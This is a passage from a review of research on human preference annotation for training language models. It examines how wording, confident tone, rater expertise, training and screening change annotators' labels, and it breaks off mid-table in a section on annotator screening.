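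To see the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. They also don't report how many verdicts would flip if the annotators were split in half at random, which would show how much of this is ordinary variation in five-person votes. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

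These results don't bear directly on expertise. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics predicted the inconsistency ratio, and found essentially no association with education (coefficient 0.008, standard error 0.009, 97 annotators). But general education is a poor measure of knowledge about reactors or software security, and the ratio doesn't measure sensitivity to wording well. The researchers suggest that people who rate technical requests without the relevant knowledge may have no real view of the harm, and propose comparing these people's ratings with those of experts. That guess is reasonable, but they had no experts to test it on. The reactor pair would be a good place to start.

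### Would annotators notice if their choice changed?

*Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment with a startling result that is easy to mistake for evidence of framing. Fifty crowd raters each picked the better answer in 20 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless models. On half of the trials, a new page then showed them one answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

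Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials. In the other 182 (91%), they wrote a justification. For example, one participant chose a detailed explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed a shorter answer that called Lucifer a planet and didn't explain the name, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This is choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. It isn't a framing effect, because the participants had already judged and both answers kept their original wording. The experiment doesn't show that anyone would have chosen differently if asked again or given a different description. A real annotation project would already have recorded the label the person meant to give.

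The 91% figure doesn't mean that people had forgotten what they chose. In 69 of the 200 justifications (34.5%), they described the answer they had originally picked, not the one on the screen. Another 42 described the substituted answer, and 71 were too vague to attribute to either ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants apparently noticed something was off but said nothing, or assumed the website had made a mistake.

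The pairs were also close calls for these participants, who agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. It isn't surprising that people can lose track of which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they chose when they had little reason to prefer either. The 18 objections came from 11 people, so the reported confidence interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent.

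The experiment does show that crowd raters monitor their own choices weakly. In at least a fifth of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that could not have led to their choice, because those reasons were about the answer they had not chosen. Researchers therefore can't find out whether a confident tone swayed annotators by asking them to explain their labels. They have to change the wording and see whether the labels change.

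### What is known about the question, the item and the answers

In a 2020 opinion paper about human evaluation of computer-generated text, *"This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?"*, Schoch, Yang and Ji warned that the phrasing of a question could bias evaluators. They also warned that published studies often didn't report the phrasing, so readers had no way to check for this bias. The paper called for better reporting but didn't measure how large such effects are.

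Later experiments have mostly changed the form of the task, which is easier to vary than its wording. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected feedback both as scores for single answers and as direct comparisons between two answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60% of the time.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label the same answers in two ways. After an hour of training, the students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two answers to each prompt or said they had no preference. A student's scores implied the same verdict as her direct choice in 60% of cases, about as often as two different students agreed when both made the direct choice (59%).

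Most of the mismatches, though, involved a tie in one of the formats. If a tie counts as compatible with any choice, the match rises to 88%, leaving about 12% of cases in which a student favoured one answer by score and the other by choice. The students never repeated either task unchanged, so the study can't show how many of these reversals were due to the change of format, and some would probably have occurred without it. Dsouza and Kovatchev did find that the format affected which items the students disagreed on. Items that divided them in one format were mostly not the ones that divided them in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only 0.2.

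Layout can also change labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues found differences between five versions of a hate-speech task that came from how the screens arranged the questions. In a more recent experiment, Beck showed annotators suggested labels and told them the labels came from an AI system. The annotators left more wrong labels in place when reporting an error also required them to supply the correct value. The most likely reason is the extra work, which would mean that a task's design can change labels even when annotators understand the task.

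All of this makes it plausible that rewording the question also changes labels, but few studies have tested that on written answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' survey included one such variation, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but they don't report its result separately. In the best experiments on question wording, people compared paths in a game, and those experiments belong with the evidence on training.

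For **the item**, the reactor requests remain the clearest case. A larger study is less relevant than it first appears. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and used GPT-4 to add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. Five crowd raters then judged whether each expanded statement was positive or negative overall. The majority judgment flipped more often when a negative statement gained a positive clause than when a positive statement gained a negative one.

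But the added clauses contain new information. A reviewer who says a product is good value and then adds that its quality is sub-par has told readers something they didn't know, and four of the five raters sensibly called that statement negative. Lior and colleagues say they use a broad definition of framing that includes such additions. Their human results don't count as evidence of wording sensitivity in the narrower sense, where the relevant content stays the same. They also paraphrased the added clauses without changing the facts, which would have made a much better test of wording, but they showed those paraphrases only to language models.

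Even if wording reliably changes harm ratings, it may not change preference labels, because the two answers an annotator compares respond to the same prompt. Suppose an alarming phrase in the prompt lowers by 15 points the score she would give to any answer that helps with the request. If both answers help, both lose 15 points and her choice stays the same. If one helps and the other refuses, only the helpful answer loses points, and her choice may change. Prompt wording should therefore matter most in safety data, where annotators often choose between an answer that helps and one that refuses. None of these studies tested this prediction.

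There is more evidence on **the manner of the answers**, at least on how confident they sound. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo missed more factual errors when the answers sounded assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined existing preference labels that developers use to train language models and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

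Hosking and colleagues controlled the tone but measured error marks, so their main result doesn't show how often a confident tone wins a comparison. Zhou and colleagues looked at preference labels, but in existing data a hedged answer may also differ from its rival in other ways, such as being vaguer or less complete. Together the studies make a fairly good case that ordinary annotators reward confidence more than accuracy justifies. Neither gives a figure for how many preference labels would change if the same content were worded a little less confidently.

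## Are domain experts less swayed than crowd raters by how an answer is worded?

Experts and crowd raters often prefer different answers, but there is little evidence that this is because experts are less swayed by wording. When both groups judged the same texts, experts caught more errors but didn't reliably respond less to wording. In a large study of literary prose, experts responded to wording more than crowd raters did.

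A gap between the groups could have three causes. Experts may detect errors that crowd raters miss. They may hold different standards of quality, and so disagree with crowd raters even about two answers without errors. Or they may discount pragmatic cues, such as a confident tone, that crowd raters take as a sign of knowledge. In a logistic model, each cause corresponds to a different weight:

log odds of choosing A = a × (B's errors − A's errors) + b × (difference in style and detail) + c × (difference in confidence)

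Experts who detect more errors have a larger *a*, experts with different standards have a different *b*, and experts who discount cues have a *c* closer to zero. Real answers usually differ in all of these ways at once. To estimate *c*, researchers have to change how confident an answer sounds without changing its claims or general style.

### Experts catch more errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied errors, language and length separately. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some imitated a learner's spelling or grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. They then checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit the plan.

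The raters, 377 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 20 "experts", judged the answers in pairs. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. The study therefore compares crowd raters with well-educated readers, not domain experts.

Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The gaps are easier to compare as probabilities.

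| Chance of preferring the correct 100-word answer to: | Crowd raters | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-word answer with several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| A 100-word answer with grammatical errors | 61% | 58% |
| A 100-word answer with spelling errors | 57% | 53% |
| A correct 50-word answer | 67% | 68% |

Experts and crowd raters differed a lot on factual errors and hardly at all on the other three comparisons. The major errors were obvious. One answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Nobody needs medical training to reject that, so the experts' advantage probably came from reading more carefully. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd raters had to wait only 20 seconds before they could answer.

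Crowd raters seem to have missed the errors, rather than noticed them and cared less. Wu and Aji came close to testing this by asking for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, crowd raters rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and correct short answers at 963, nearly a tie. If they had seen the errors, they would presumably have rated those answers lower.

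The evidence on length is less clear. Wu and Aji say the experts were the least biased towards longer answers, judging by how often each group chose them. But the answers' ratings suggest the opposite. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, the 100-word version beat the 50-word version by 92 points among crowd raters and 154 among experts. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, or about 33 comparisons per version. This leaves each rating from the experts uncertain by roughly 60 points, so the difference between the groups could be chance.

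The experts weren't free of order effects. They tended to favour the answer shown second, while the crowd raters tended to favour the first.

### Translators and the paraphrased translation

Translation allows a better test of wording, because two translations can express the same meaning in different words. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd raters and professional translators score the same translations of news articles on a scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, each passage got one score from a pool of 276 crowd raters and three from a pool of six professionals.

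People wrote three of the ten German translations. For one of these, linguists paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures.

| English to German | Crowd raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Ordinary human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
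| Highest-scoring machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-scoring machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The paraphrase came fifth of ten in the crowd ratings and third in the professional ratings, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd raters are biased towards literal translations that are easy to rate, while professionals can see that the paraphrase is correct.

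The scores, however, suggest that professionals also penalized paraphrasing. Crowd raters scored the paraphrase about 0.2 points below the average of the two ordinary human translations, and professionals scored it about 0.7 points below. Professionals' scores were more spread out, but the drop was still similar as a share of each group's full range, at 39% for professionals and 47% for crowd raters. The paraphrase ranked higher with professionals mainly because they marked the machine translations down so heavily. The best machine translation trailed the ordinary human translations by about 0.15 points with crowd raters and 1.1 with professionals.

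So the professionals responded much more strongly than the crowd raters to the faults of machine translation, but they weren't clearly more tolerant of unusual wording. Some of what they disliked in the paraphrase was probably inaccurate, because heavy paraphrasing had apparently changed the meaning in places. When a separate group of professionals marked individual errors, their penalty for major errors was at least twice as large for the paraphrase as for either ordinary human translation.

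The official evaluation of the same translations is another reason to doubt that only crowd raters have this bias. Its English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they put the paraphrase last of the ten. They used a different scale and procedure, so the comparison isn't clean.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) predicted that expert translators would give more nuanced ratings than non-experts, and the results from both language pairs fit that prediction. For Chinese to English, crowd raters placed one of the two human translations seventh, and all ten of their average scores fell between 4.83 and 5.11. Professionals put both human translations first. If a group barely distinguishes between texts, wording will also seem to have little effect on its ratings.

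### Patients can't check what doctors can

The gap in knowledge between experts and crowd raters is larger in medicine. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer such questions, and had a language model answer them too. Four practising physicians judged the accuracy of the model's answers. The researchers combined the physicians' verdicts and classed 56% of the answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

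Lay participants then rated a selection of these answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers, without knowing who had written which. They found the less accurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the advice.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube and that lung reduction is an elective procedure. An AI gave a smoother but vaguer answer, that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A physician can use medical knowledge to tell which answer is right, while a patient has little to go on except how the answers read.

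Length doesn't explain the success of the less accurate AI answers, which averaged 40 words compared with 47 for the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. But participants rated the AI answers easier to understand, at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers.

These results do not measure whether physicians are less sensitive to wording than lay participants, because physicians judged accuracy while lay participants rated trust and other qualities, and differences in wording between answers were not controlled.

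### In fiction, experts respond more to wording

Short pieces of fiction usually contain few facts to check, so a gap between expert and lay readers is unlikely to come from fact-checking. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups saw pairs of literary excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI system. They chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to a famous author's style, without knowing who had written either.

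Some of the AI excerpts came from commercial models prompted with the same instructions as the human writers. Others came from ChatGPT after the researchers had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the famous author's complete works. The table gives the chance that a reader would pick the AI excerpt. The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Chance of choosing the AI excerpt | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
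|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an interaction test, which is needed to support a claim about expertise. Experts and non-experts differed significantly in how much they favoured AI or human writing, both for the prompted models (p < 0.001 for both quality and style) and for the fine-tuned one (p < 0.001 for quality and p = 0.021 for style).

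The change between procedures is more relevant to wording. The writers and the AI systems worked from detailed instructions about content, so much of what fine-tuning changed was probably how the model wrote. On writing quality, the MFA-trained readers' log odds of choosing the AI excerpt rose by about 1.3 after fine-tuning, more than twice the general readers' increase of about 0.5. The difference between the two increases is more than three standard errors, on a rough calculation that treats the four estimates as independent.

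Chakrabarty and colleagues think that fine-tuning worked by removing AI mannerisms, especially clichés. They found that MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts that a detector flagged as AI-written, while general readers did not avoid them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so a flag was nearly the same thing as AI authorship. The effect of the detector's score on quality judgments corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13, the same as the study reported for prompted AI against human writing.

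Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16% of the detector score's effect on MFA-trained readers before fine-tuning; afterwards, their share was indistinguishable from zero. Clichés were therefore part of what these readers disliked, but most of the effect must have come from something else.

Several other differences may have widened the gap. The MFA-trained readers had written the human excerpts. None of them judged their own, but they may have recognised the habits of writers with similar training. General readers barely agreed with one another about the prompted excerpts (kappa of 0.08 to 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the MFA-trained readers reached 0.41 to 0.58. Some general readers may have been choosing carelessly, which would make the group look less responsive. The fine-tuned excerpts also covered only 30 of the 50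 authors.

The results of a smaller comparison, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), are compatible with a lasting difference between experts and lay readers. The groups' preferences on writing quality were 38.7 percentage points apart before fine-tuning and 6.7 points apart afterwards, and the remaining gap wasn't significant. But each group had just 90 comparisons in the fine-tuned condition, so the 95% confidence interval for that gap is wide. It runs from about −8 to 21 points, which includes the 12-point gap in the larger study.

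These readers were mostly applying different standards. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes such standards with a simple formula:

reader's score for a text = Σ (the reader's weight for a feature) × (how much of it the text has)

The study estimated weights for individual readers from five public datasets of human and AI stories. The weights fell into distinct profiles that correlated strongly with expertise. Some of what looks like experts' better judgment may therefore be a difference in what they value.

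In fiction, wording is much of what a reader is supposed to judge, so a novelist who rejects a paragraph for its clichés is doing the job properly rather than showing a bias. The results still count against the general idea that expertise makes people look past wording, because expert readers notice more of it. A doctor who dislikes a chatbot's chatty style might mark down a correct answer that a patient would find clear, although none of these studies tested that.

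### Does a confident tone persuade experts less?

Hosking and colleagues come closest to measuring this with their cautious and assertive answers, although their "experts" were the researchers themselves. These are the shares of answers that crowdworkers and researchers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
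| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors and the researchers reported more. If the researchers' labels are right, this suggests that the assertive tone discouraged the crowdworkers from looking for errors or made false claims seem true to them. If they had missed the same share of errors whatever the tone, they would have reported more errors too.

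The researchers weren't misled by tone, but that doesn't show that experts resist it. The researchers had written the tone instructions and expected assertiveness to hide errors, so they may have searched the assertive answers harder. Their samples were also small. The percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference with a p-value of about 0.10.

The researchers also weren't domain experts in most of what they judged, which included product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so both groups could look things up. As with the coffee advice, the gap may have more to do with effort than knowledge. A crowdworker earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven or more kinds of error.

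Shekar and colleagues varied the stated source of an answer rather than its wording. Lay participants trusted highly accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. The experts therefore weren't judging the medical content alone, though it can be reasonable to trust an answer less after learning that a machine wrote it.

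### Familiarity with a topic didn't protect people

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a dataset in which a language model restated factual claims in five ways. The new versions cited an unnamed authority, claimed wide agreement, or used emotional, sensational or prestigious language. For example, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas." A second model checked that the main claim hadn't changed.

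To see whether the wording affected people, researchers asked 120 crowd raters to judge 20 claims each as accurate or inaccurate, without looking anything up. They then rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5. Nobody saw two versions of the same claim. Half of the 2,400 judgments concerned false claims, and in 55% of those judgments the rater called the claim accurate.

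Wording significantly affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but not true ones (p = 0.23). De Lima and colleagues report framing effects when people rated their familiarity at 4 or 5, but not when they rated it at 1 or 2. If that is right, it counts against the idea that knowing a subject protects people from being swayed by wording.

The study doesn't show that wording swayed raters with high familiarity, though. They accepted 66% of false claims in the original wording, 78% in the emotional wording and 73% in the prestigious wording. The researchers tested each figure against the 50% expected from guessing, rather than against the original wording, and all three were significantly higher. This shows that people who thought they knew a topic tended to accept false claims about it, even without added framing.

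It's unclear whether the emotional wording made them worse. The p-value of 0.02 for the original wording implies that that result is based on only about 50 judgments. With groups of that size, the difference between 66% and 78% has a p-value of about 0.17. De Lima and colleagues also didn't test whether wording had a larger effect at high familiarity than at low. At low familiarity, acceptance ranged from 44% for claims of wide agreement to 57% for prestigious language, and none of the six versions differed significantly from guessing.

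The wording could have changed who counted as familiar, because raters reported their familiarity after reading the claim. A "legendary blues guitarist" may sound more familiar than a guitarist with no description. Each familiarity level might then contain different kinds of people for different wordings, which would make the comparison unreliable.

Above all, self-reported familiarity is not expertise. Someone who owns several blues records may rate her familiarity a 5 without knowing where any of the musicians were born. In the FrameRef study, people became more confident as familiarity rose, but worse at rejecting false claims. Real experts should be better at rejecting them, as the educated raters were in Wu and Aji's study. FrameRef is more useful as a warning about recruitment, because a developer who selects annotators by asking how well they know a subject may end up with people who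 are confident and easily misled.

### Separating knowledge from resistance to cues

Wu and Aji's study gives the clearest evidence for error detection, because they deliberately added errors and asked about accuracy alone. The fiction studies support different standards, since fact-checking is unlikely to explain their results. Hosking and colleagues and De Lima and colleagues changed the cues directly, but neither study had an independent group of domain experts. None of the studies can be used to estimate c, the weight on confidence, for domain experts and lay raters judging the same answers.

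Even in an experiment that changed only the tone, experts' knowledge could look like resistance to tone. Suppose cardiologists and crowd raters compare two answers about a drug, one of which gives the wrong dose. The researchers make the wrong answer sound more confident, and only the crowd raters switch to it. The cardiologists may not have switched because they knew the dose, and they might follow tone as readily as the crowd raters when they don't know the answer.

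Researchers could test whether experts discount a confident tone or just know the facts by including claims that neither group can check, such as the result of an unpublished trial. If cardiologists are still less swayed by tone than crowd raters on those claims, they are discounting it. If they are less swayed only on claims they can check, the difference comes from their knowledge, and their labels will depend on wording no less than anyone else's on questions they can't answer.

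## Does training annotators make their labels depend less on wording?

Training changes the labels people give, but no study has shown that it makes those labels less dependent on wording. In the most relevant experiment, training changed people's choices, and so did rewording the question. Training may therefore replace the influence of one phrasing with that of another.

### Teaching people a rule for choosing

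In the vehicle game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants mostly compared paths of three moves. The researchers tried to steer them towards picking either the path with more points so far or the path that gives up fewer points compared with perfect play. If one path makes a detour for a coin and the other drives straight towards the destination, the detour has more points so far, but the direct path gives up fewer.

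The researchers tried three ways of getting people to choose by an intended rule. They showed some participants each path's points, or its shortfall from perfect play, beside the path, without telling them to use the figure. They trained others to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, using 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. For a third group, they changed only the question. The table shows how often choices matched the intended rule.

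| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Control group | Steered group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% | 39–42 |
| Figures displayed | Perfect play | 55.9% | 75.8% | 42–43 |
| Training and question | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 10 |
| Training and question | Perfect play | 68.8% | 75.4% | 10 |
| Training and question, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% | 10 |
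| Training and question, then a new game | Perfect play | 72.9% | 72.6% | 10 |
| Question only | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% | 9 |
| Question only | Perfect play | 69.9% | 68.7% | 9 |

Training towards the points rule raised the match by about 22 percentage points, and it still worked when people moved to a space game with different scores. Training towards perfect play had a smaller effect, which disappeared in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned the points rule. There was also less room to improve, because the control group already followed the perfect-play rule 73% of the time.

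People who had learned the points rule answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the controls answered "Which path do you prefer?" The controls had also learned what "score so far" meant, so many of them could probably have answered the score question correctly without the practice. To show how much the training added, the experiment should have asked an untrained group the score question too.

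The small groups are another problem. Each person gave about 50 labels, and the significance tests treated those labels as independent. On a rough calculation, if labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 10-point effect of the question would be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, while the 22-point effect of training would still be about 3.9.

The researchers also discarded data from people who failed comprehension and attention checks. In the main training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 controls but only 1 of the 11 people who learned the perfect-play rule, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

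People followed the points rule even though many had doubts about it. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), they gave it an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the perfect-play rule. Training can evidently make people's labels fit a rule they wouldn't have chosen. This is useful if the rule is good, but a developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether the annotators agree with it.

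The effect of a new question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, some participants answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers designed this question to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it shifted choices significantly towards the perfect-play rule, which was the target of a different question.

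Annotators trained to choose the answer with fewer factual errors might apply that rule whether they are asked which answer is "better" or which they "prefer", so rewording the question would change fewer labels. But their labels could still depend on how the training manual is worded. If it described the same rule as "choose the more trustworthy answer", annotators might pay more attention to tone. An experiment could test for this by training two groups with manuals that word the same rule differently, then asking half of each group which answer is "better" and the other half which they "prefer".

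In this game, anyone who knows the scores can calculate which path a rule favours. Annotators can't do this for most written answers, so they may find a rule about "helpfulness" much harder to learn and have more opportunity to judge an answer by how it sounds.

### Training readers to look past style

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether brief training could direct readers' attention away from style. Crowd raters judged whether a person or a language model had written each of five short texts. When the model was GPT-3, untrained raters were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

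The researchers then gave 1,170 new raters one of three kinds of training. One group read that repetition and factual mistakes were useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead. A second group practised on three texts and got the correct answer and an explanation after each guess. A third group practised on pairs of texts. Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the three texts and 53% after the pairs. Only practice on the three texts produced a significant improvement overall, and that improvement wasn't significant for stories, news articles or recipes separately.

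People's explanations changed more. Clark and colleagues labelled 150 comments from untrained raters and 150 from raters who had practised on single texts. The share of these labels that concerned form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47% to 33%, and the share that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%. But explanations aren't a reliable guide to what influenced people. Crowd raters in the choice-blindness experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made, and Clark's raters may have repeated the kinds of reasons they read during practice.

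Practice also made people more confident. The share of answers that raters marked as "definitely" human or machine rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points. Judging the training by the annotators' confidence would have made it seem much more successful than it was.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well people can recognise text from current models. Recognising machine-written text is also a different task from choosing the better answer. The instructions result is still a useful caution, because warning people that style could mislead them barely helped. In philosophy, asking people to reflect before answering has also failed to remove framing effects, even among professionals.

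### Instructions have biases of their own

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets in which crowd workers wrote questions and other test items. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern of words, and about 61% of the items people then wrote followed it too. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the collected questions began "What is the name".

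Some of that similarity could come from the task itself, since a dataset about how long events last will contain many questions beginning "How long". Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment with graduate students in language processing. When the instructions contained examples, 68% of the students' questions about duration followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without examples. In another task, 32% of questions followed the "What is the name" pattern with examples and 8% without.

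These students presumably understood annotation better than most crowd workers, yet the examples still influenced them. But there were only 10 students, and they were writing questions, which gives people more opportunity to copy a phrase than choosing between two answers does. Examples plausibly affect preference labels too. If most of the preferred answers in a training manual are long or confident, annotators may learn to associate those traits with good answers, even if the manual contains nothing about length or tone.

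Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. Annotators could still copy patterns, but they would be less likely to all copy the same one. Adding more examples alone may not be enough, because workers exaggerated a pattern even in some datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples.

The checklist from Draws and colleagues can help designers find such problems before they collect labels. Its 12 questions come from a similar list for business decisions. One question is whether irrelevant information could influence judgments, which would cover a confident tone. Others are whether conspicuous details could sway people, whether an early item could become a reference point for later ones, and whether people might overestimate their own ability. When a designer finds a likely bias, Draws and colleagues recommend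 measuring it, changing the task or reporting it with the data.

None of the 12 questions is about whether rewording the task would change the labels. A task designer could easily add that question, but would have to run the task with two wordings to answer it.

### Guidelines, rubrics and calibration

Recent projects train annotators more thoroughly than Clark and colleagues did. *MedMeta* (2026), a test of how well language models summarise medical research, gave annotators a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each level. Before starting, they practised on examples that showed the correct scores and the reasons for them. This step, called calibration, teaches people to use the scale in the same way.

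*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how traditional annotation projects usually work. Several annotators label the same documents, and the organisers measure agreement and revise the guidelines where the annotators disagree. New annotators label documents with known answers, and if agreement is too low, the organisers retrain them or, preferably, improve the guidelines. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, recommends a similar process for doctors, lawyers and other domain experts.

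Better guidelines should make labels depend somewhat less on wording. *Thomson* cites a review which found that 77% of guidelines for human evaluation had at least one weakness, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale. Coyne points out that OpenAI told its annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Annotators who have to guess what the guidelines mean may look for hints in how each question is phrased.

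Another remedy is to ask narrower questions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time, and they also agreed more with the researchers. Separate questions plausibly make labels depend less on small changes in a question's phrasing, because annotators don't have to decide how much safety matters compared with helpfulness. But the comparison measured agreement, which can also rise when everyone responds to the same cue.

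Calibration has the same limitation when organisers judge it by agreement. There seems to be no published experiment that calibrates only some annotators and then tests them all on reworded preference pairs.

### How laboratories chose their annotators

From early on, OpenAI relied heavily on its researchers' judgments to guide and select annotators. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the team sent a labelling company instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. The InstructGPT team, as described earlier, also used agreement with researchers to select its annotators.

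For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, reasoning that people who wrote well would also judge well. It didn't filter them by agreement.

| Project | Annotators agreed with one another | Annotators agreed with researchers |
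|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 2020 | 72% | 77% |
| InstructGPT, screened annotators | 72.6% | Not listed |
| InstructGPT, unscreened annotators | 77.3% | Not listed |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Not listed | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | 61.7% | Not listed |

OpenAI's higher agreement with researchers may not come from screening and training, because the projects used different texts and some comparisons are much harder than others. In the summarisation project, agreement between the researchers themselves ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. That difference is about as large as the gap between the two projects (77% and 63%).

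In the InstructGPT study, the unscreened annotators agreed with one another more often than the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues had hired the unscreened group from the same companies to check whether the model pleased people who hadn't supplied its training data. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the difference may not be due to screening, but it is hardly evidence that screening increases agreement. The summarisation team also reported no benefit from leaving out workers with poor agreement.

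More recent figures are somewhat higher. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, with ties allowed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of relabelling answers that already had verified human labels. People working without AI tools matched those labels 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of task, while people and AI together matched them 77% to 87% of the time. The larger gain came on objective tasks, where AI tools can check facts. Help checking facts might reduce annotators' reliance on tone more than training does, though an AI assistant could also introduce its own preferences.

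### Why screening can select people with the same biases

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with experts as a standard criterion for deciding which annotators to keep. These "experts" may be the project's researchers, in which case screening will favour annotators who respond to wording as the researchers do.

Suppose a screening test has 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone chooses it. In the other 40, the answers are equally good but one sounds more confident, and the researchers chose the more confident answer in 30 of these pairs. The table shows how three candidates would score.

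| Candidate | Matches on 60 clear pairs | Expected matches on 40 close pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the confident answer in a close pair | 60 | 30 | 90% |
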